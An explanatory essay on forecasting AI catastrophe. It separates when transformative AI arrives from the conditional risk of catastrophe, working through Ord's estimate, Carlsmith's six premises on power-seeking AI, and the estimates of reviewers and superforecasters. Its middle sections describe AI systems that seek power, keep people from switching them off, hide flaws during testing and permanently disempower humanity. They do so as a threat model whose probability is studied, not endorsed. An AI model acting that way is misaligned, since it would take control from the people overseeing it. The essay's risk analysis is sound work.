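# Separating when transformative AI arrives from how likely it is to end in catastrophe

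## Arrival, conditional risk and how they combine

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a harm of comparable size and permanence, such as the collapse of civilisation or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Researchers and forecasters often express this risk as a single percentage, called P(doom), and their estimates vary widely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite estimates of 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject.

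The figures vary partly because some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include much more. There is also no standard procedure for producing them, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and each one reflects a person's own judgment of when powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to align with human aims, how well institutions will govern it and how it might fail. A low figure may therefore come from someone who thinks advanced AI is safe, or from someone who thinks it is dangerous but far off.

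Asking about the date and the danger separately removes that ambiguity. This is an example of decomposition, which means estimating a probability by estimating its parts and combining them. In a direct estimate, the forecaster gives a single number without splitting the question.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect is comparable to the industrial revolution's. A forecaster's arrival distribution gives the probability that such AI arrives in each period and the probability that it never arrives. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that the AI has arrived. Total risk is the probability of catastrophe by a stated date, and it already includes the chance that the AI arrives late or never.

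The probability that transformative AI arrives and the conditional risk of catastrophe must refer to the same kind of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Multiplying the probability of arrival for one of these milestones by the conditional risk for the other does not give a valid estimate of the overall risk from either.

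The horizon is the end date of the period an estimate covers, such as 2070 or 2100. AI that arrives after the horizon adds nothing to the total, and neither does a catastrophe that happens after the horizon, even if the AI that caused it arrived long before. The lag is the time between AI's arrival and the catastrophe it leads to. Growiec and Prettner allow for a long lag. In their account, AI may destroy humanity soon after taking over, or it may start out with good aims and lead to disaster much later through side effects that build up unnoticed.

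If AI arriving in the second half of the century carries a 15% long-run risk of catastrophe, and a third of those catastrophes would come after 2100, then an estimate for 2100 should use a conditional risk of 10%. Some models derive the conditional risk from a hazard rate, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as the monthly chance of catastrophe for a world that has so far escaped it.

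The definition of catastrophe also has to fit the forecast's horizon. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failing to recover by some date differs from losing the ability to recover at all. An estimate "by 2100" could mean either, so the forecaster has to say which.

### The formula

In words, total risk by a horizon T is a sum over arrival periods. For each period, take the chance that the AI arrives then, multiply it by the chance of catastrophe by T given arrival then, and add up the results. In symbols, with Aᵢ for arrival in period i and C for catastrophe by T:

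P(C) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ) × P(C | Aᵢ)

The AI can first arrive in only one period, and the periods together cover every way its arrival could lead to catastrophe by T, so the total probability is the sum of the probabilities for each period. For each period, the probability that the AI arrives then and catastrophe follows by T equals the probability of that arrival times the probability of catastrophe by T given that arrival. This is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability.

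Multiplying P(A) by the probability of catastrophe given arrival does not require the two events to be independent. Independence is required only when multiplying P(A) by the unconditional P(C). The conditional probability already accounts for any connection between the date of arrival and the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a similar split, in which they multiply the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the chance that it proves permanent. They describe the product as "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". Engineers who assess nuclear reactors multiply probabilities in the same way, in what is called probabilistic risk assessment.

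The formula assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only after transformative AI arrives. Growiec and Prettner make this assumption by assigning zero AI risk to the branch where transformative AI does not appear. A forecaster who thinks weaker systems could also cause a catastrophe has to add a term for that risk.

### When the dates move

In an invented example, a forecaster looking ahead to 2100 thinks transformative AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, perhaps because that leaves less time for safety research. The forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the AI arrives by 2030, 20% if it arrives in 2031–2040 and 10% if it arrives in 2041–2100. Later the forecaster comes to expect AI sooner and revises the arrival probabilities but keeps the three conditional risks the same.

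| Arrival period | Conditional risk by 2100 | Arrival chance, before | Contribution, before | Arrival chance, after | Contribution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 30% | 9% | 60% | 18% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 40% | 8% | 25% | 5% |
| 2041–2100 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Later or never | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | 19% | 100% | 24% |

Before the revision, the total risk of catastrophe is 19%. The AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so the average risk conditional on arrival is 19/90, or 21.1%. This average weights each period's conditional risk in proportion to the chance that the AI arrives in that period. Multiplying the average by 90% gives the 19% total again, so a single conditional figure works as long as the arrival chances for each period don't change.

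After the revision, the AI has a 95% chance of arriving by 2100. Someone who kept only the old average risk of 21.1% would multiply the two and get a total of 20%, but the correct total is 24%. Only about one point of the five-point rise comes from the greater chance that the AI arrives by 2100. The other four come from probability moving into the more dangerous years, which a single average doesn't show.

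The shortcut can even get the direction of the change wrong. If the three conditional risks are reversed, so that early arrival carries 10% and late arrival 30%, the revision lowers the total risk from 17% to 14%, because this forecaster now considers earlier arrival safer. Applying the old average of 18.9% to the new 95% probability of arrival would show the risk rising to 18%.

An average conditional risk can also mislead someone judging a policy. If some measure prevented every arrival in 2041–2100 in the first set of numbers, that 20% of probability would move to "later or never". Total risk would fall from 19% to 17%, but the average conditional risk would rise from 21.1% to 24.3%, because the remaining arrivals are the more dangerous ones. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem for recovery after a disaster, where a measure that prevents the milder catastrophes makes the remaining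 ones look worse on average even though overall risk falls. They advise comparing the joint probabilities.

### When forecasters disagree

Equal totals can hide very different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner show this with a chain of four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives within the period, that it takes over the main decisions in society, that its goals are misaligned with human welfare, and, where they are aligned at first, that nobody can correct them if they later go wrong. One of their illustrative scenarios, "Radically Agnostic", sets all four at 50%. Catastrophe given arrival then has a probability of 37.5%, and the total is just under 19%. In another, "Machines of Loving Grace", arrival is certain, the conditional risk is 19.5%, and so is the total. (They match each scenario to a well-known person's public estimate but stress that the component values are their own.)

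These two positions give almost the same total risk until the AI arrives. When it does, the agnostic's estimate doubles to 37.5%, and the other stays the same. Total risk can also differ between scenarios with the same chance of arrival. A third scenario, "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", has the same 50% chance of arrival as the agnostic one but a total risk of about 0.01%.

Dependence also matters when averaging over such disagreements. Suppose two views deserve equal weight. One gives arrival a probability of 0.9 and catastrophe given arrival 0.5, while the other gives 0.3 and 0.05. Their total risks are 45% and 1.5%, which average 23.25%. Averaging each factor separately gives a mean arrival probability of 0.6 and a mean conditional risk of 0.275. The product of these means is 16.5%, more than a quarter lower than the average of the totals.

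What it loses is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities are high together and low together. Write A for the arrival probability, R for the conditional risk and E for the average over views. Then

E[A × R] = E[A] × E[R] + Cov(A, R)

In the example, the covariance is 0.0675. Adding it to the product of the averages, 0.165, gives the true mean, 0.2325. The covariance is positive because the view that assigns the higher probability to AI's arrival also assigns the higher conditional risk. If the two views swapped their conditional risks, the covariance would be −0.0675 and the true mean would be 0.0975, well below the product of the averages. Multiplying the averages gives the true mean only when the covariance is zero.

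Someone who gives both views equal weight and wants a single conditional risk to multiply by the mean arrival chance of 0.6 needs the mean overall risk divided by that chance, 0.2325/0.6, or 38.75%. This is higher than the plain average of the two conditional risks, 27.5%, because arrival is itself evidence about which view is right. The first view gave arrival a chance of 0.9 and the second 0.3, so once the AI has arrived the odds are three to one in favour of the first, and the conditional risk is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.3875.

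Medians are harder to combine than means. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of arrival and the conditional risk at 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. Both medians are 0.5, and multiplying them gives a total risk of 25%. But the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median total is 9%. No correction term can recover that figure from the two medians, so calculating it requires each forecaster's pair of answers.

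### Toby Ord's one in ten

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave an early and influential estimate of this form in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Critical Review of The Precipice* reports that Ord put the total risk over the next century at one in six, with about ten percentage points of it from AI whose goals conflict with ours. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat in the book that the numbers are a guide to the right order of magnitude.

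Ord explained the ten percentage points in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, an 80% chance that humanity would still be in charge of its future after the transition. The conditional risk is therefore 20%, and the formula with a single arrival period gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The catastrophe in this estimate is humanity losing control of its future, and Ord added that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone.

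Ord based his 50% on what typical AI experts and the public believed. The book's chapter on AI, which *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, starts from a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The chance by 2100 must be at least as high, so Ord's arrival figure is the lowest consistent with that estimate. If he had used 70% with the same conditional risk, his total would have been 14%.

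The 20% has less support. Ord's main reason was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, thought 20% was a strong claim about a disaster that people would cause themselves and nobody wants. Ord replied that danger had not stopped states from building nuclear weapons, and that the developers who press ahead will tend to be those who believe the risk is small. This exchange is about conditional risk, and either position is compatible with any view of when AI will arrive.

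Ord also remarked that his 10% was not very different from someone else's 2%, since it takes little evidence to move such an uncertain number by a factor of five. That is fair for the total, but a person can reach 2% either by giving arrival a 10% chance and keeping Ord's conditional risk, or by keeping his arrival chance and cutting the conditional risk to 4%. The first person disagrees with Ord only about whether AI will arrive this century, and will be just as worried as he is if it does.

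*Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that Ord's figure is far too high. One of its objections, which concerns the arrival part of the estimate, is that AI experts have forecast badly before, with inflated hopes in the 1950s and 1960s and again in the 1980s. In those decades experts expected AI too early, but their more recent errors have been in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys held a year apart.

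Ord now expects transformative AI fairly early, and told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date was 2038. He meant systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least doubled the pace of science. On that view, arrival this century is much more likely than 50%. If it were 90%, for example, the old conditional risk would give a total risk of 18%. But reusing the old conditional risk was the mistake in the worked example, and it may be wrong here too, because Ord thinks the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. The milestone has also changed, from AI smarter than humanity to AI that is already changing the world. The two milestones could be far apart in time, since Ord thinks a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years to become good at senior jobs.

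### Calibration

The formula guarantees that the total agrees with its parts, but not that the parts are good estimates. The usual test of such estimates is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events and about twenty of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 20%. The test requires a collection of forecasts, because a 20% forecast for a single event is compatible with either outcome.

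A global AI catastrophe is a single event of this kind, with no earlier cases to count. If it happens, there may also be nobody left to score the forecasts. Growiec and Prettner relay a warning that users of the forecasting platform Metaculus have little to lose by predicting survival, because their points won't matter if everyone is dead. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster had put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 19% and another at 2%, and the year 2100 passes without one. The first had given that outcome a probability of 0.81 and the second 0.98, a ratio of about 1.2. More than seventy years of waiting would therefore shift the odds towards the second forecaster by only about a fifth.

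Forecasts of arrival are easier to check than forecasts of conditional risk, because they involve dates and intermediate milestones that can be checked before any catastrophe. Even so, few have resolved, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave AI a 10% chance of outperforming human workers at every task by 2025. That did not happen, but a 10% event fails to happen nine times in ten, so the outcome is almost no evidence about whether 10% was the right number. Forecasts of conditional risk cannot be tested even this much until transformative AI arrives.

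## Carlsmith's six premises and the forecasters who tested them

Ord's main reason for a 20% conditional risk was that the people working on alignment found it hard. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) breaks the same kind of estimate into six premises and argues for each. Joe Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. More than thirty other people have since assigned their own probabilities to his premises. One premise is about timing and the rest are mostly about danger, so comparing their answers shows whether they disagree about timing or about danger.

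### The six premises

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that seek power and those systems will permanently take power from humanity. He excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI for terrible ends.

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness because it models only the board. Carlsmith deliberately set the capability threshold below human-level AI,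 and he accepts that some APS systems might not be very threatening.

The worry is that a system whose objectives differ from what its designers intended may try to gain power and keep people from switching it off, because power helps with almost any objective. For Carlsmith's purposes, a system is safe enough if it never does this in the situations it encounters after deployment, even if it would misbehave in others.

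Each premise in the table is conditional on all those above it.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
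| High-impact failure: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith wrote little about timing. For his 65%, he drew on research by his colleagues, including a model by Ajeya Cotra in which the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was above 65%. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

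The 20% doubt about incentives comes from the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of which plan strategically, will do most of the useful work. The premise can hold even if nobody wants the danger, just as there is an incentive to make flammable tables if people buy tables and flammable ones are the only kind anyone can make.

He was less pessimistic about the difficulty of alignment than many of his colleagues. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well in every situation. But developers can also limit what a system can do and where they use it, and ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system hides them. The premise also compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that looks good enough to deploy, and he was unsure how often unsafe systems would look that good.

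A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten people into correcting the problem, so he gave the failure premise only 65%, even assuming the pessimistic premises before it were true. Going from that much damage to the loss of human control is a very large step, and he gave it 40%. He said he hadn't thought much about the last premise.

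Carlsmith was unsure of all these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one in which somebody builds the systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates later used a distribution for each premise instead of a single figure and arrived at 1.6%.

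### Taking out the timing premise

Dividing 5.1% by 65% removes the timing premise and leaves a conditional risk of 7.9%. Multiplying the probabilities of the other five premises gives the same figure. So in 2021 Carlsmith believed that if APS systems became feasible by 2070, humanity had about a 92% chance of reaching 2070 without this kind of catastrophe.

The split between arrival and risk depends on what counts as arrival. Carlsmith's timing premise requires only that people could build APS systems, even if they choose not to. Counting the incentives premise as part of arrival makes the arrival probability 52% and the conditional risk 9.9%, and the total stays the same. Neither version exactly matches the arrival of transformative AI. Feasible APS systems need not have transformed anything yet. AI that disempowered humanity would certainly be transformative, as Carlsmith notes, but that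 is the outcome he is trying to forecast.

The 7.9% also covers only catastrophes up to 2070. Carlsmith says a later end date would raise his numbers, so 7.9% understates the long-run danger he saw in these systems.

### Why he doubled the estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report that raised the total to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but timing alone could hardly account for the change. Even if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, a conditional risk of 7.9% would bring the total to only 7.9%. If the probability of feasibility by 2070 stayed at 65%, a total of 10% would need a conditional risk of 15.4%, about twice the original. Earlier dates could have raised the average conditional risk by shifting probability into more dangerous years, but that isn't the explanation he gave.

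Carlsmith explained in a May 2023 essay that the change came from his view of the danger. He worked back from the 5% and the 65%, as above, then imagined facing a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He asked himself whether he would then feel 92% sure of being fine, and expected to be "more than 8% scared".

A forecaster can expect to become somewhat more worried as the arrival of AI becomes certain. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile before the place where it would have been. If the passengers reach that point and see no sign, their risk rises to 10%, and they could have predicted that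 it probably would. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the equivalent rise is from 5.1% to 7.9%. Any further rise has to come from him learning, or deciding, that AI would be more dangerous on arrival than he thought.

Probability theory also limits how often such revisions should happen. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If a forecaster at 5% saw a 60% chance of later moving to 10% or more, that average would be at least 6%, not 5%. The chance that a probability will grow at least x-fold can't exceed 1/x, so in 2021 Carlsmith should have seen at most a 50% chance that his estimate would ever double. It more than doubled soon afterwards. He considered whether new evidence explained the change, and concluded that he may have been wrong the first time.

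Carlsmith himself raises an objection to the argument from expected fear. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't revise their estimate now for that reason. He answers that he generally trusts his future self more, since his future self will have seen more. This is a reason to distrust the original 5%, but it doesn't show how to choose between 10% and 20%.

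### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve people reviewed the report and gave probabilities. In the table, conditional risk is the product of each person's probabilities for every premise except timing, and the total is the probability they gave for catastrophe by 2070.

| Reviewer | Timing | Conditional risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
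| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 7.9% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 13.8% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 15.2% | 12% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 17.1% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 46.2% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 56.6% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 90.3% | 77% |

(A second anonymous reviewer left one premise blank and put the total below 0.001%. Wallace gave no answer on the last premise, which the table treats as certain.)

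Most of the disagreement is about danger, not timing. The totals in the table range from 0.4% to 77%, excluding Thorstad's, which would dominate the comparison. If everyone adopted Carlsmith's 65% for timing but kept their own conditional risk, the range would still be 0.9% to 59%. If they instead adopted his conditional risk and kept their own timing, it would shrink to 0.8% to 7.1%.

Lifland, a forecaster, is the clearest example of someone who agreed with Carlsmith on timing but not on risk. Both gave 65% for timing, but Lifland's total probability of catastrophe was six times as high. He put alignment difficulty at 75% and disempowerment at 80%, while Carlsmith put both at 40%. Those two differences multiply the total by 3.75, and Lifland's higher answers on incentives and high-impact failure account for the rest.

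Garfinkel expected APS systems later than Carlsmith did. He also put alignment difficulty at 15%, because he thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. With Carlsmith's timing, his total would have been 0.9%, less than a fifth of Carlsmith's. Thorstad, a philosopher, thought APS systems more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did. His total was one in five million because he put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%.

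Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall probability of catastrophe at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace, also a philosopher, gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, but put the risk if they did at more than twice Carlsmith's figure. The anonymous reviewer put the chance of feasibility at 90% but expected warning signs and corrections to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. If both learned that APS systems had become feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the reviewer's would barely change.

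### Do long chains understate risk?

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave his overall estimate as 65%. He suspected that multiplying a chain of premises had made the result too low. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy, which he defined as listing the stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to reach a small answer.

His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so less than a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, compared with about 74% on prediction markets.

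Yudkowsky argues that adding stages can push any overall probability estimate towards zero, because forecasters make a combination of errors. They fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by the time the early stages had come true, they overlook other routes to the outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 100%.

Failing to update on earlier steps can cause a large error. Suppose that two pictures of the world are equally likely. In one, institutions are incompetent and each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance. In the other, they are competent and each step has a 10% chance. The chance of all three steps happening is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. Each step taken alone has a 50% chance, but once the first has happened, incompetence is the more likely explanation, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third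 rises to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the same 36.5%. A forecaster who keeps all three steps at 50% gets 12.5%, about a third of the correct figure.

The multiplication is still valid, because the chain rule holds for any number of stages. Silver's case also proves little about his inputs. Replacing his combined 25% for the last two stages with the market's 74%, while keeping his first four at 50% each, raises the original forecast from 1.6% to only 4.6%. Most of the pessimism was in the early stages, and we can't tell from a single surprising win whether 50% was too low for those.

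Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had hoped it would work, and that he had decided how high the probability must be for him to sign up before he built his model. He thinks listing the steps makes a forecaster think each one through, and he objects to drawing a general rule from two examples. That objection is fair, and laboratory experiments on compound events are better evidence of the general tendency than either side's anecdotes.

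Carlsmith's numbers are sensitive to small errors of this kind. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the total from 5.1% to 12%. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suspects that something like this happened. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every premise will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n premises. That is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two.

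Carlsmith had tried a shorter version, in part to guard against this bias. It kept timing at 65%, put alignment difficulty at 35%, and merged all the later premises into one at 20%. If using more premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher total, but it gave 4.6%, less than the six premises did. The two sets of numbers are slightly inconsistent, because the three premises are true whenever all six are, and so their total should be at least as high. He doubted, probably rightly, that the exercise could do much to correct his biases, because he had worked with the six premises for so long.

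Soares ran the same check on himself. His three answers of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%, while his quick answers to all six premises gave 69%. He was certain of the incentives premise, so the question about alignment difficulty was effectively the same both times, yet he gave it 95% in the three-step version and 90% in the six-step one. The extra steps lowered his total by about a tenth, which would be far too little to explain the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

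Soares also doubted that the stages were as separate as they look. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could usually kill everyone, so few accidents would fall in between. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to this and had been considering raising the disempowerment premise. Raising it from 40% to 80% would bring his total to 10.3%, but only if high-impact failure stayed at 65%. Given the first three premises, his 2021 numbers put a 39% chance on a trillion-dollar failure that people manage to contain. If such failures are rare, that probability would have to be reassigned to other outcomes. Moving all of it to total defeat would raise Carlsmith's overall risk to 12.8%. If it all moved to no major failure instead, high-impact failure would fall to 26%, disempowerment would rise to 100%, and the overall risk would stay at 5.1%. A strong correlation between two premises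 raises the total only when it raises the chance that both are true.

Carlsmith agrees that his premises give a lower bound on the risk, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all of them being true. He doubted that such cases made up as much as half of the risk. Even if they did, the total would be about 10%. Lifland put the risk of catastrophe through the six premises at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, so by his estimates the premises cover at least three quarters of the risk.

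### Is survival the conjunction?

Soares has a further objection, about which side of the argument has to clear all the hurdles. In Carlsmith's version six things must go wrong, and humanity escapes if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks that survival is what needs many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, which makes the risk 77.5%. (These aren't his own estimates.)

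Carlsmith had already restated his argument in terms of survival and estimated a 95% chance of it, but Soares thought this didn't help. In the restated version, humanity can still survive in any of six ways, so a person who is moderately uncertain about each will estimate a chance of survival close to 100%.

Both structures are valid, and they must agree once every branch has a number. The 22.5% is the whole chance of survival only if humanity certainly dies whenever one of the three conditions is missing. Carlsmith's reply was that it doesn't. Timelines might turn out short and the problem easy, for instance, or a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem. Assume that humanity survives whenever all three conditions hold, and write s for its chance when they don't:

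P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

If s is 50%, the probability of survival is 61%. Matching Carlsmith's 95% would require an s of about 94%. The disagreement is therefore about how likely survival is when things go partly wrong. Rewriting the premises can't settle that, but it can show that accepting Carlsmith's 5% means assuming an s of about 94%, which is hard to defend for someone who also thinks the three conditions matter a great deal.

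Lifland objects more to how the argument affects readers than to its logic. He argues that asking how a catastrophe would come about leads people to picture one AI system, or a few, escaping control, when they should ask how humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys such a system. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing an AI that disempowers humanity. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, but a reader who imagined a single typical developer would answer 5%. That answer would be correct if either all ten or none would release such an AI, so the size of the bias depends on how much developers share methods and mistakes.

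Carlsmith's premises cover this in principle, because they refer to some deployed systems and to the combined effect of their power-seeking. He also thought Lifland's alternative was too broad, because the probability of reaching a good and stable future depends on human misuse of AI and on dangers unrelated to AI, which his report leaves out. Lifland accepted that, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to rule out even the obvious catastrophes. Lifland's point is useful to anyone estimating the failure and disempowerment premises, because a low estimate needs a reason why even the least careful developer won't cause the disaster.

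### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers had thought about AI risk for years, and people who take up the subject tend to be worried about it. With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions about world events. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, answered individually. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and more superforecasters joined. The final figures are medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

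| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

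The superforecasters thought APS systems more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, so timing can't explain their lower estimate of catastrophe. They also gave higher figures for incentives and alignment difficulty. The first four premises multiply to 10.4% using their 2023 medians and 13.5% using Carlsmith's figures, so the two forecasts are close on the chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070. They differ much more on what would follow such a failure, since the last two premises multiply to 38% for Carlsmith and 2% for the superforecasters.

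Part of that gap comes from value judgments rather than forecasts. Whether the permanent loss of human control would be a catastrophe depends on what one thinks the AI systems would do with the future and how much that future would be worth. Carlsmith saw this as largely a question of ethics and felt little need to defer to the superforecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for this premise with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to 0.5%, still a tenth of his. He moved only slightly towards them, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and they have little track record on questions about events this far off.

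The product of the median answers for each premise need not equal the median total, so a fair comparison has to use each forecaster's own answers. In 2023 the median total was five times the product of the medians, which is consistent with the multiple-stage fallacy, but in 2022 the total was lower than the product, at 0.3% against 0.9%.

In 2022, 13 of the 21 forecasters gave a total equal to the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding. They probably calculated it, so the match is no evidence that the product agreed with a separate judgment. Another four gave ranges, bounds or averages that can't be compared with the product. The remaining four gave clear totals that differed from it. Three of these were higher, as Yudkowsky would predict: 15% against a product of 0.4%, 5% against 0.007%, and 5% against 2.8%. The fourth was lower, at 12% against 16%. The several-hundredfold gap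 between 0.007% and 5% is hard to attribute to mild underconfidence, though. It suggests that the forecaster misread the conditional questions or was thinking of a different catastrophe when giving the total.

The superforecasters also answered simpler questions that separate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives from how dangerous it would be. In May 2023 their median probability that AGI would exist was 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a median 6% chance that loss of control over it would, by 2200, drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential. Multiplying the 40% and 6% medians, as if they were one person's beliefs, gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200.

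That person would put the conditional risk at 6% on these questions, but at only about 1.3% on Carlsmith's premises (the stated total of 1% divided by 80%). Part of the difference comes from the milestone, because AGI is a harder target than APS systems and the superforecasters thought it half as likely by 2070. Even if every catastrophe in their 1% required AGI, the conditional risk would be no more than 2.5% (1% divided by 40%). The other 3.5 percentage points must come from catastrophes after 2070 or from ones that don't fit the six premises, unless the answers are inconsistent. The AGI question covered 130 more years, and nobody asked the superforecasters how much of their 6% fell in that period.

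## The Future Fund contest of 2022: multiplying uncertain factors

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published separate probabilities for the arrival of AGI and for catastrophe given AGI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change them. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he thought better estimates could save the fund from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars.

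| Question | Published probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

The contest defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world as much as that would. AI that drove humanity extinct would also count.

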